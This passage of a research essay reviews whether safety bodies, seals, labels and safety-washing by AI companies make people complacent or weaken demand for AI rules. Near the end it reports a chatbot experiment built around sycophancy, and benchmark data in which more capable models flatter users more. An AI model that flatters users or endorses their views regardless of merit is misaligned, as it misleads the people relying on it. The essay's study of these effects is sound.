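The study has limits. About two-thirds of the participants had put themselves forward, and all of them reported their own behaviour. In every survey, more than 93% said they could trust the government to communicate the facts, so the study provides little evidence about people who strongly distrust their government.

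Larger studies mostly found that people with more trust took more precautions. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, surveyed 23,733 people in 23 countries. They analysed the data in 75 ways, and each time people with more trust in their government took more precautions, with a typical coefficient of 0.173. They also followed 7,785 people over time and found that precautions declined more slowly among those who began with more trust. If trust had gradually made people less careful, their precautions should have declined faster.

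*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as vaccination and compliance, though the results varied a good deal. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis*, a review of 151 studies, likewise concludes that a positive relationship is "not self-evident".

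Whom people trust also matters. In *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, a study of several countries, trust in national and local institutions predicted mask wearing and social distancing, but trust in national political leaders did not. A technical body may therefore influence people's precautions more than the minister who speaks for it.

A Danish study asked 2,816 participants to rate their own compliance during the first lockdown and to record their daily activities, since people may overstate how well they obey rules. The diaries showed that people with more trust in the authorities complied better, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trust hardly makes us careless and complacent in crisis situations*. People with more trust in their fellow citizens rated their own compliance slightly lower, but their diaries showed no clear difference.

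All of this evidence is correlational, and some people may both trust the authorities and follow rules because they are conscientious. That explanation is less convincing in Singapore, because people did not become more conscientious when the advice on masks changed on 4 April.

The Chinese study *Risk-driven or authority-based?* found that trust in the government and in experts weakened the link between how much risk people perceived and how well they complied. The paper presents this as a drawback of trust, because people who see a danger may leave it to the authorities. But the link would also weaken if trusting people followed the rules whether or not they were afraid, in which case trust would protect the people who felt safest.

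### Who could take less care with AI

Ordinary people take few precautions of their own against an AI catastrophe, so they have little to stop doing if they feel protected. But many smaller harms depend on whether people check AI systems and their work. An employee can read an AI system's work before sending it, an employer can decide how much of that work someone must review, and a company building a product on another company's model can test the model again for its own customers.

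Even a modest drop in checking can cancel the benefit of a safer model. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system that makes 20 serious mistakes in every 1,000 letters. Staff catch 80% of them, so four reach customers. An outside body then tests the system, the developer repairs some faults, and the number of mistakes falls to 15. If staff still catch 80%, only three reach customers. If they catch 73%, about four do, the same as before the repairs. If they catch 60%, six do, which is more than before.

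The better the staff were at checking, the less they have to relax to undo the gain. If they go from missing 20% of mistakes to missing 27%, about a third more get through, but a manager would hardly notice the share caught falling from 80% to 73%.

This office is more like the medicine cap example than the levee example, because the person who takes less care is not the one who gets hurt. An employee who skims letters may never hear about the customer who lost a claim, whereas a family that stops preparing for floods may at least learn from the damage to its own home.

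*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from car safety and other fields, makes a similar point about AI. It cites risk compensation among drivers, who may respond to the extra safety of seat belts by taking more risks, up to the level they are willing to accept. The paper concludes that AI safety has to cover the larger system in which people use a model, and that regulation should make companies deploying AI better able to notice and act on risks. It argues by analogy and does not measure how much less carefully people use a model that has passed a test.

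Developers may also take less care if someone else will bear the cost of an accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines it for companies that build the most advanced AI. Insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, but an insurer that has to pay for accidents may demand precautions. Safety improves only if those demands reduce risk more than the company's carelessness increases it. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that sets conditions is less likely to make a developer careless than one that only approves.

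*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to study how safety work moves between companies. A general-purpose developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make its AI model. Specialist companies then adapt it for particular uses and share the revenue with the developer. A weak minimum standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard. For example, a developer that knows the specialists must meet the standard may leave more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for the developer and the specialists can improve both safety and performance.

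The companies in this model understand the rules and respond to them in their own interest. Safety work falls after a safety measure arrives, which resembles complacency, but nobody in the model feels falsely secure. Better public information about the standard would therefore not solve the problem, and the remedy is to change whom the standard covers.

Competition can also lead people to take less care, which can look like the effect of feeling protected. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simple game in which unsafe development was faster and paid better but carried a risk to the participants themselves. They often chose it even when that risk could be as high as 0.9, the highest level in the experiment. Players who took such a large risk are unlikely to have done so because they felt safe. The game is far simpler than running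 an AI company, but it suggests that a developer that cuts its own tests after an outside evaluator gets involved may be doing so because it is in a hurry, not because it feels protected.

None of these four works measured whether approval from a safety organization makes people check AI less. An employer could find out fairly cheaply by giving all its staff the same AI-written letters with the same planted mistakes, and telling a random half that a government institute had tested the system. If that half caught fewer mistakes, the news about testing would be the cause. The employer could tell another group that the institute had tested the system and advises users to check every letter. Experience with masks in Singapore suggests that people who trust the institute would follow that advice, although wearing a mask takes much less effort than reading a thousand letters carefully.

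## Whether visible oversight weakens demand for stronger rules

Office workers can check the letters an AI system writes, but moving away would not protect a family from an epidemic that someone designed with AI's help. Ordinary people can act against harm on that scale only through politics, by voting, signing petitions, giving money to campaigns and telling pollsters that they want stricter rules. If safety organizations make people complacent about the gravest risks, the complacency should therefore show up mainly as weaker demand for rules.

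Demand for stronger rules can weaken through complacency, but it can also weaken for good reason. Suppose the risk starts at 1 unit, and a proposed law would remove half of whatever a safety body leaves. The law is worth its cost if it removes at least 0.2 units. If the body removes 40% of the risk, 0.6 units remain and the law would remove 0.3, so it is still worth passing. Someone who believes the body removes 70% will think the law would remove only 0.15 units, and will wrongly oppose it. But if the law were so expensive that it had to remove at least 0.4 units, it would be worth passing only without the safety body, when it would remove 0.5. People who judged the body correctly would then be right to drop their support.

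### Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance

The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a government agency can quiet the public while changing little. Suppose farmers are angry about what a railway charges them. The government sets up a commission to keep rates fair, and the farmers stop protesting because someone now seems to be dealing with the problem. The railway keeps sending lawyers to the commission's hearings, and a few years later the rates are much as they were. Edelman called what the farmers received symbolic reassurance.

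This theory is hard to test because people go quiet for many reasons. The farmers might stop protesting because the commission actually cut their charges, or because each would have to give up time for a campaign whose benefits all would share. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) objected to explanations based on public "apathy" because apathy, unlike quiescence, is a state of mind that nobody can observe. Reassurance is also a state of mind, so a historian who finds that protests faded after an agency opened cannot tell from this whether the agency reassured anybody.

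It is also easy to call an agency symbolic before it has done anything. A blogger used the word in Econlib's *a must read* (2010) to criticize enthusiasm for Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal bureau to protect borrowers. The bureau later made companies repay billions of dollars to consumers, so people who felt reassured by it were at least partly right.

In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) examined the psychology of how government actions shape what people believe and do. Researchers can test part of this in an experiment by telling a random half of the participants about a protective measure, then asking everyone whether they want a stronger one.

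### When a mild measure displaces a stronger one

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary programmes in which companies limit the harm they do to the environment. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

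Malhotra and his co-authors see this as a source of corporate power because a company can spend a little on a voluntary programme and avoid a law that would cost it far more. Some of the response may have been reasonable, since a programme that covers a whole industry should prevent more harm than one that covers a single company. The result for officials is still worrying because they have more influence over the rules than voters do. The findings also suggest that one AI company's safety team would reduce public demand for regulation less than a voluntary pact among all the leading companies, like the one President Trump sought in September 2026.

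Visible oversight could also strengthen demand for rules. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered whether support for a law might rise after companies adopt the practice it would require, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People may reason that a law can't be very burdensome if some companies already do what it requires. Similarly, an AI company that tests its models thoroughly could make compulsory testing seem less burdensome.

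A government's own mild measures can also displace stronger ones. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax, in most cases $40 a ton. Some participants could also choose a "nudge", a policy that changes people's behaviour without forcing or charging them. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants could choose both policies, so choosing the nudge did not rule out the tax.

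| Experiment | Support for the tax when the nudge was not on offer | Support when it was |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 55% |
| Second, ordinary description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| Second, with the tax's cost to households stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Third | 45% | 26% |
| Third, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| Fourth, with the nudge offered first | 61% | 43% |
| Fifth, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
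| Sixth | 70% | 60% |
| Sixth, with the nudge's small effect explained | 70% | 72% |

Some of these drops could be chance, including both in the second experiment, but pooling the environmental results gives a clear fall of 0.30 standard deviations. People gave up on the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem, so the pension nudge shows that they weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Professional experience did not prevent this effect. The nudge also reduced support among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy.

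Participants in the first experiment rated the nudge as effective as the tax (3.2 for both), although the tax would cut emissions far more. Their *ê* for the nudge was therefore much too high. When the researchers explained in the sixth experiment how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax returned to 72%, while support for the nudge hardly changed (79%, versus 82% without the explanation). A safety institute that is frank about its limits might therefore preserve demand for stronger rules without losing much support for itself.

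Overestimating the nudge only partly explained the drop in support for the tax. Support also recovered, to 73%, when participants learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, so people had partly been looking for a way to avoid paying. This motive is probably weaker for AI rules, because companies would bear most of the visible costs and many Americans say they would welcome slower development. The experiments also offered people a new policy, whereas a safety institute already exists and people may have come to trust it over several years. The effect of such trust could be larger or smaller than 0.30.

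Research on climate engineering, which means cooling the planet or removing carbon dioxide from the air, gives less consistent results. Critics worry that hearing about these methods will make people less willing to cut emissions. Some experiments found a small drop in support for cuts, and others found none. In one German experiment, people who had read about reflecting sunlight away from the earth bought more carbon offsets than people who had not. They may have found the technology frightening, or concluded that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering it. A safeguard against AI risk could likewise strengthen demand for rules if it frightens people or if they take it as a warning.

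### What people assume when nobody mentions safeguards

In an experiment reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had feelings. Some then learned that the company had safeguards to make the model less likely to suffer, some learned that it had none, and a comparison group learned nothing more. Everyone answered the same question on a scale from support to opposition.

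Among the public, 60% of those who learned that there were no safeguards chose one of the first two answers on the scale, as did 34% of the comparison group and 30% of those who learned that safeguards existed. With about 250 people in each group, the 4-point gap between the last two figures could easily be chance, but the 26-point gap between the no-safeguards group and the comparison group is unlikely to be.

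Telling people that safeguards existed barely changed their answers, but telling them there were none changed their answers a great deal. The simplest explanation is that people who hear nothing already assume there are some safeguards. This fits the Melbourne survey, in which many people felt protected by AI rules they could not identify. If people also assume that somebody is checking for AI's dangers to humans, that belief has already weakened demand for rules, and a new safety body may weaken it very little further. Telling people truthfully that nobody checks a certain kind of model could then have a much larger effect than announcing a new institute. However, the experiment was about harm to an AI model, and saying outright that a company has no safeguards may also make the company sound callous.

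### Trust in governments and trust in AI companies

Evidence about demand for AI rules comes mostly from surveys. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey of American adults, support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI averaged 4.7.

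The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support is among people who score one standard deviation higher on each measure. The figures compare people who are alike on the other measures in the table and on characteristics such as age, sex and income. In the columns headed "equal perceived risk", the people compared also see the same amount of danger in AI.

| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, equal perceived risk | Bans | Bans, equal perceived risk |
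|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments (index) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is the best predictor of support for both policies. People who trust AI companies more want less done to slow AI, and this link is about half as strong when comparing people who see AI as equally dangerous. Trust in companies may therefore weaken demand for stronger rules partly by reassuring people that AI is less dangerous.

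The positive figures for trust in governments compare people who have equal trust in AI companies and AI technologies. Among such people, those who trust the government more are slightly more likely to want AI slowed down. Taken by itself, trust in governments goes with less support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and for bans (−0.20), because people who trust governments usually trust AI companies and technologies as well, and people who trust all three tend to want less done to slow AI.

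A safety institute's effect on demand for stronger rules depends on what else it leads people to trust. When Bullock and colleagues measured trust in governments with a single direct question, its coefficient for support for slowing AI was 0.09, compared with −0.38 for trust in AI technologies. If these were causal effects, an institute that raised trust in the government by one standard deviation would increase demand slightly. Raising trust in AI technologies by about a quarter of a standard deviation would cancel this increase (0.09 / 0.38 = 0.24). An institute that tests companies' models and reports that they have improved could easily raise trust in AI technologies by that much.

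The index in the table, which also covers whether governments have the power to regulate AI, had larger coefficients than the direct question. People who think regulation is hopeless have little reason to ask for it, so evidence that a government can control AI companies may strengthen demand for regulation. If so, a regulator that has visibly made a company change something would strengthen demand more than a body that only publishes reports.

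Any reassuring effect of trust in overseers is probably small. Multiplying Pauer and colleagues' coefficient for trust and perceived risk (−0.16) by the 0.49 in the table gives a fall of about 0.08 standard deviations in support for slowing AI, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. Even if the correlation of −0.31 between trust in governments and perceived risk from AI were entirely causal, the fall would be only about a quarter of a point. These estimates cover only the effect that passes through perceived risk, and they assume that trust lowers perceived risk and that lower perceived risk reduces support for slowing AI.

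That assumption may well be wrong. Bullock and colleagues asked about trust, risk and policy in one survey, so they could not test which came first. Someone who already wants AI banned may describe it as dangerous to justify that view. The questions also overlap, since agreeing that AI may harm future generations is close to agreeing that governments should slow it down. Respondents answered in the summer of 2023, before Britain opened its AI Safety Institute.

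### Wanting regulation and choosing who writes it

A larger and more recent survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seems to contradict the result for AI companies. In December 2025, researchers asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and the average answer was 5.3 out of 7. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference too small to rule out chance. When the researchers looked only at whether people agreed, the link was in the same direction and a little clearer. By that estimate, if 70% of people with low trust agree that AI requires regulation, about 75% of those with high trust do.

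The two surveys asked about very different things. Slowing or banning AI would stop companies from doing what they want, but a person can agree that AI requires regulation while picturing mild rules that the companies would welcome. Trust in the companies could therefore weaken demand for strict rules without reducing general support for regulation.

Another part of the same study supports this reading. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants preferred safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but governments over firms by only about 3. The preference for governments was weaker among people who trusted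 technology firms and stronger among people who trusted their government. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they deserve some caution.

Differences in method may also explain part of the disagreement over companies. The figure of 0.13 comes from comparing people who see similar risks in AI, so it leaves out any effect that trust has by making AI seem safer. Some participants may have given high answers to everything. About 39% failed a question meant to catch careless readers, and high trust in government had almost the same coefficient (0.12) as high trust in firms, as one would expect if some people prefer the top of the scale. Bullock and colleagues guarded against this better in their measure of support for slowing AI, because one of its three questions asked whether people opposed regulation.

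Across the surveys, people who perceived more risk from AI were more supportive of regulation. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the need for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and they more strongly preferred putting safety first. So a safety organization that lowers perceived risk will probably also reduce demand for strict rules, unless it convinces people that stricter rules would work.

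### Which organizations are likely to weaken demand

A voluntary programme that the companies run and all of them join is the type of oversight most likely to weaken demand for strict AI rules. Malhotra and his co-authors found this effect in experiments, and the surveys of AI are consistent with it. A regulator that people have seen controlling a company is more likely to strengthen demand, though the evidence is only correlational. A government testing institute without legal powers could strengthen demand by making regulation seem more practical, or weaken it by making people trust the companies' products.

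In Britain, at least, the institute's existence has not stopped MPs from asking for stronger rules, though unlike most voters, those MPs had studied the institute closely. The business secretary did not give the institute's work as the reason for rejecting compulsory testing.

To find out how ordinary voters respond, researchers could tell participants that a testing programme finds and fixes 40% of the dangerous faults in new AI models. They would randomly split these participants into three equal groups, told that the programme is run by the AI companies, by a government institute that relies on the companies' cooperation, or by a regulator that can block a model's release. Half of each group would also read that 60% of the dangerous faults remain. The study would need two comparison groups, one that reads nothing about testing and one that reads that nobody tests the models, because people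 who read nothing may assume that somebody does.

Participants would then say how dangerous they think AI is, how much they trust the companies, and whether they support a law making companies pay for any harm their models cause. The researchers could also measure behaviour by letting participants give part of their fee to a group campaigning for the law. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for the carbon tax, the study would need about 175 people in each group. For an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, it would need about 2,450. Every programme fixes the same share of faults, so a bigger drop in support when the companies run it would mean that people were responding to who ran the programme rather than to how much it protected them.

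## Safety-washing and whether it persuades people

Safety-washing is critics' term for misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. For example, a company can announce a testing programme that fixes almost no faults. If the announcement alone calmed customers and voters, the company would get much of the reward for being careful without paying for the work.

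The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term and used the oil company Chevron as an example of greenwashing. Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. It reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though the post cites one book for this claim and notes in a footnote that it might be misleading. A commenter replied that people working on AI ethics had already used the word "safetywashing" in 2018.

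The preserve presumably helps the butterflies, but the advertisements mislead by suggesting that the preserve is typical of the company. In the notation of the first section, *e* is small but not zero, and the advertising raises *ê* far above it. An AI company could have the same effect, without saying anything false, by talking about its small safety team in every interview.

### Claims that outrun practice

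In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could still have spent the promised computing power on similar work elsewhere before the four years ended.

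That promise was unusual in including a number and a deadline. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025 by searching for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". In these documents, the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but leave it unclear who would answer for actual harm. In one document, Google warns about users trusting an AI system too much, calls on governments for guidance, and recommends caution about new liability rules because the wrong ones might "place unfair blame" or stifle innovation.

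De and colleagues interpreted the companies' language but did not check whether the companies did what they described, so their study can't show that the companies fell short of their claims. It does help explain why outsiders can rarely tell. For example, Anthropic wrote that it was "committed to evolving our approach", and almost anything the company did afterwards would be consistent with that commitment.

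Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI developers in a race may be tempted to overstate how responsible they are, and that outsiders' limited access to the systems makes this easier. Companies usually justify restricting access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. These can be good reasons, but they also explain why the public learned about the missing computing power from insiders rather than from an audit.

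### Ordinary progress under a safety label

A company can also apply the label "safety" to work it would have done anyway. The LessWrong post gives the example of a start-up that was training AI models to operate other companies' software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". On the post's reading, the company's argument was that the work would gather feedback about what people want. But the work would also make the product more useful, so the company had a strong commercial reason to do it.

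In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a numerical way to detect such relabelling. They studied benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever models become more capable in general, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

The researchers ran their main analysis on 26 chat models. They took each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and combined them into one capability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They scored the benchmarks so that higher meant safer,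 so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
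| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues regard correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they report that the capability tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. This comparison slightly favours their argument, because a score built from many tests correlates with each test more strongly than the tests do with one another. If the capability score captures 71% of the variation in test results, a typical capability test correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to this, so they behave much like ordinary capability tests. Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, resembles them less clearly.

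Different measures of the same property can rank models differently. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 85% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first gets 0.21 and the second 0.13, because the score also rewards being right more often. In the researchers' data, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while performance on a measure of calibration alone correlated with it at only 0.20. A company that reported the Brier score as evidence of honesty about uncertainty would mostly be reporting its model's accuracy.

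Ren and colleagues name one developer, Google DeepMind, that used a benchmark in a misleading way. Half of the questions in BBQ, a test for social bias, contain enough facts to settle the answer, so that half mainly measures reading comprehension (a correlation of 0.77). The benchmark's designers included it for comparison with the ambiguous questions, but the company presented its results on that half as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not accuse the company of deliberate deception.

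A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. A company's claim of improvement becomes misleading when the company takes credit for a special effort, or when readers conclude that the model is safer overall. Greater capability may also make the model flatter people more, as the figure for sycophancy suggests.

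*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A reader objected in the comments that the size of the improvement matters more than the correlation. If every model scored between 80.0% and 80.8% on a safety test, the safety and capability rankings could match perfectly, yet a company would have no meaningful improvement to advertise. A co-author replied that the team used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks. The objection seems right, and a good test would report both the correlation and the size of the improvement.

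The correlations are now out of date, since they come from 26 models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which today's systems far surpass. With so few models, the correlation of 0.62 could also plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with new models or benchmarks.

Later research has shifted from what benchmarks measure to how well they predict behaviour. *Safety Washing*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the term to mean that current tests systematically overestimate a model's safety. It describes five ways this can happen and proposes an index for auditors. In this sense, safety-washing can occur without anyone intending to deceive, since a company could believe its own test results and be wrong. The wider meaning is useful to auditors, but it makes it easy to mistake criticism of a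 test for an accusation of dishonesty.

### Promises that companies later weaken

In 2018 Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, which described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

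The change does not show that Google was insincere in 2018, since the promise stood for more than six years and the company gave reasons for dropping it. But someone who heard about the promise in 2018 and missed the later blog post would still rely on it. Companies have more reason to publicize a new promise than its withdrawal, so *ê* may stay high after *e* has fallen. No published study appears to have measured how many people notice when an AI company withdraws a commitment.

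In April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its policy on severe risks that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This exception weakens the company's promise by making it depend partly on the least careful competitor, but it also lets readers know in advance when the requirements might change.

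### Whether seals and labels reassure people

Safety-washing can make people complacent only if it persuades them. Most experiments on whether it does have tested seals and certificates, which are a short way to claim that an AI system is safe.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. These people may be more trusting in general, which could partly explain the result, but it fits what practitioners say. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels modelled on those for household appliances. The issuer's credibility was one of the main influences on their trust. One interviewee called the label "very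 consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

Other studies found that labels raise trust. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) concluded from 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease worries about privacy and data protection. In three other experiments, a simple label increased people's trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, and people who had seen labelled systems trusted unlabelled ones less. People could therefore trust a careless company that bought a label more than a careful one that chose not to.

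Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. About a quarter of them had an AI adviser and received no information about its quality. Another quarter learned that TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, had certified the AI system, and another that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. The last group had a human adviser.

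| AI adviser | Trust (out of 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (out of 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about quality | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified by TÜV | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The differences in trust and investment could easily be due to chance. With about 130 people in each group, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so a modest effect remains possible. The descriptions also warned people with the certified adviser that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and people with the proven adviser that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. A company advertising a seal would probably leave out such warnings, so the experiment may understate a seal's effect in an advertisement.

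The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although they never saw the proof and few could have followed it. That feeling might make someone less inclined to ask questions, but here it did not noticeably change how much they invested.

Trust and perceived risk were strongly linked in the same data. All participants saw the same investment portfolio and had to judge its riskiness independently of the adviser's performance, yet those who trusted their adviser more thought the portfolio less risky (a correlation of −0.48). The certificate and the proof did not raise trust, so the experiment cannot show whether more trust would have made the portfolio seem safer. It does show that trust and perceived risk can be strongly linked even when advertisers have no easy way to use that link.

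People also misread what a seal covers. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early years of online shopping in which a seal certifying a website's business and security practices also raised customers' expectations of the products. Similarly, someone who reads that a government institute has tested whether a chatbot will help with hacking might conclude that the chatbot's medical advice is sound.

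The most direct evidence that certification makes people less careful comes from an experiment with 644 people, presented in 2026. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, certification raised trust and lowered vigilance before people used the system, but the effect faded once they had experience with it. If that is right, a seal matters most for risks that people cannot judge by using a system, such as whether a chatbot would help a terrorist.

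### Statements about ethics

In the experiments so far, written descriptions of ethical measures have persuaded people less than seals have. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) reports two survey experiments in Belgium on AI projects in government. Some participants read about measures to make a project ethical, such as human oversight, limits on data collection and safeguards against discrimination. The information had little or no effect on their trust or their support for the project. Their existing trust in government and their concerns about privacy were much better predictors.

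Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then described AI systems that help drivers plan, park and steer. Confidence in driving with the system was nearly the same with "trustworthy" (3.42 out of 5) as with "reliable" (3.50). "Trustworthy" raised only two ratings, for how easy to use and how benevolent the technology seemed. With 13 comparisons, two or more would look significant by chance about one time in seven if the comparisons were independent. Every participant read one of the two words, so the study cannot show whether either is more reassuring than no label.

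None of these experiments measured how dangerous people think advanced AI is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, and only about 12% used survey experiments. The empirical studies rarely covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The evidence on seals therefore applies best to ordinary products. Poll results fit the idea that signals that take little effort to send have little effect, since Anthropic's reputation for caution has not won it much trust among young Americans.

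### When a name tells people what a product can do

Research on driver assistance shows more clearly that wording can change what people think is safe. Several car makers sell systems that steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, giving the names but not the manufacturers. For "Autopilot", the name Tesla used, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist". About 6% thought it would be acceptable to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with about 3% for the others.

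Many of the drivers had probably heard of Autopilot, so some of the difference may come from years of news and advertising. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in an experiment with 90 people, who all drove the same car with the same system. Half knew the system as "AutonoDrive" and got a briefing that stressed its abilities, while the other half knew it as "DriveAssist" and got a briefing that stressed its limits. People in the AutonoDrive group thought the system was more capable and were more willing to do risky things, such as holding a phone, while using it. Because the briefings also differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

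These results are more worrying than most of those for seals, perhaps because the name "Autopilot" suggests how to behave. A seal indicates that someone approves of a product, but a driver who hears "Autopilot" may infer that the car can manage without them. If this explanation is right, claims about what an AI system can do unsupervised are the most likely to make people careless. Managers may check software less carefully when a company calls it an "autonomous employee" than when it calls it "responsible AI", though no study has compared the two labels.

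### Whether warnings undo the effect

Honest warnings might counter reassuring language that can mislead people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

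The simple AI banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem slightly less objective. But people who saw them were about as sure as everyone else that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection, which is a serious concern when legislators are considering such labels.

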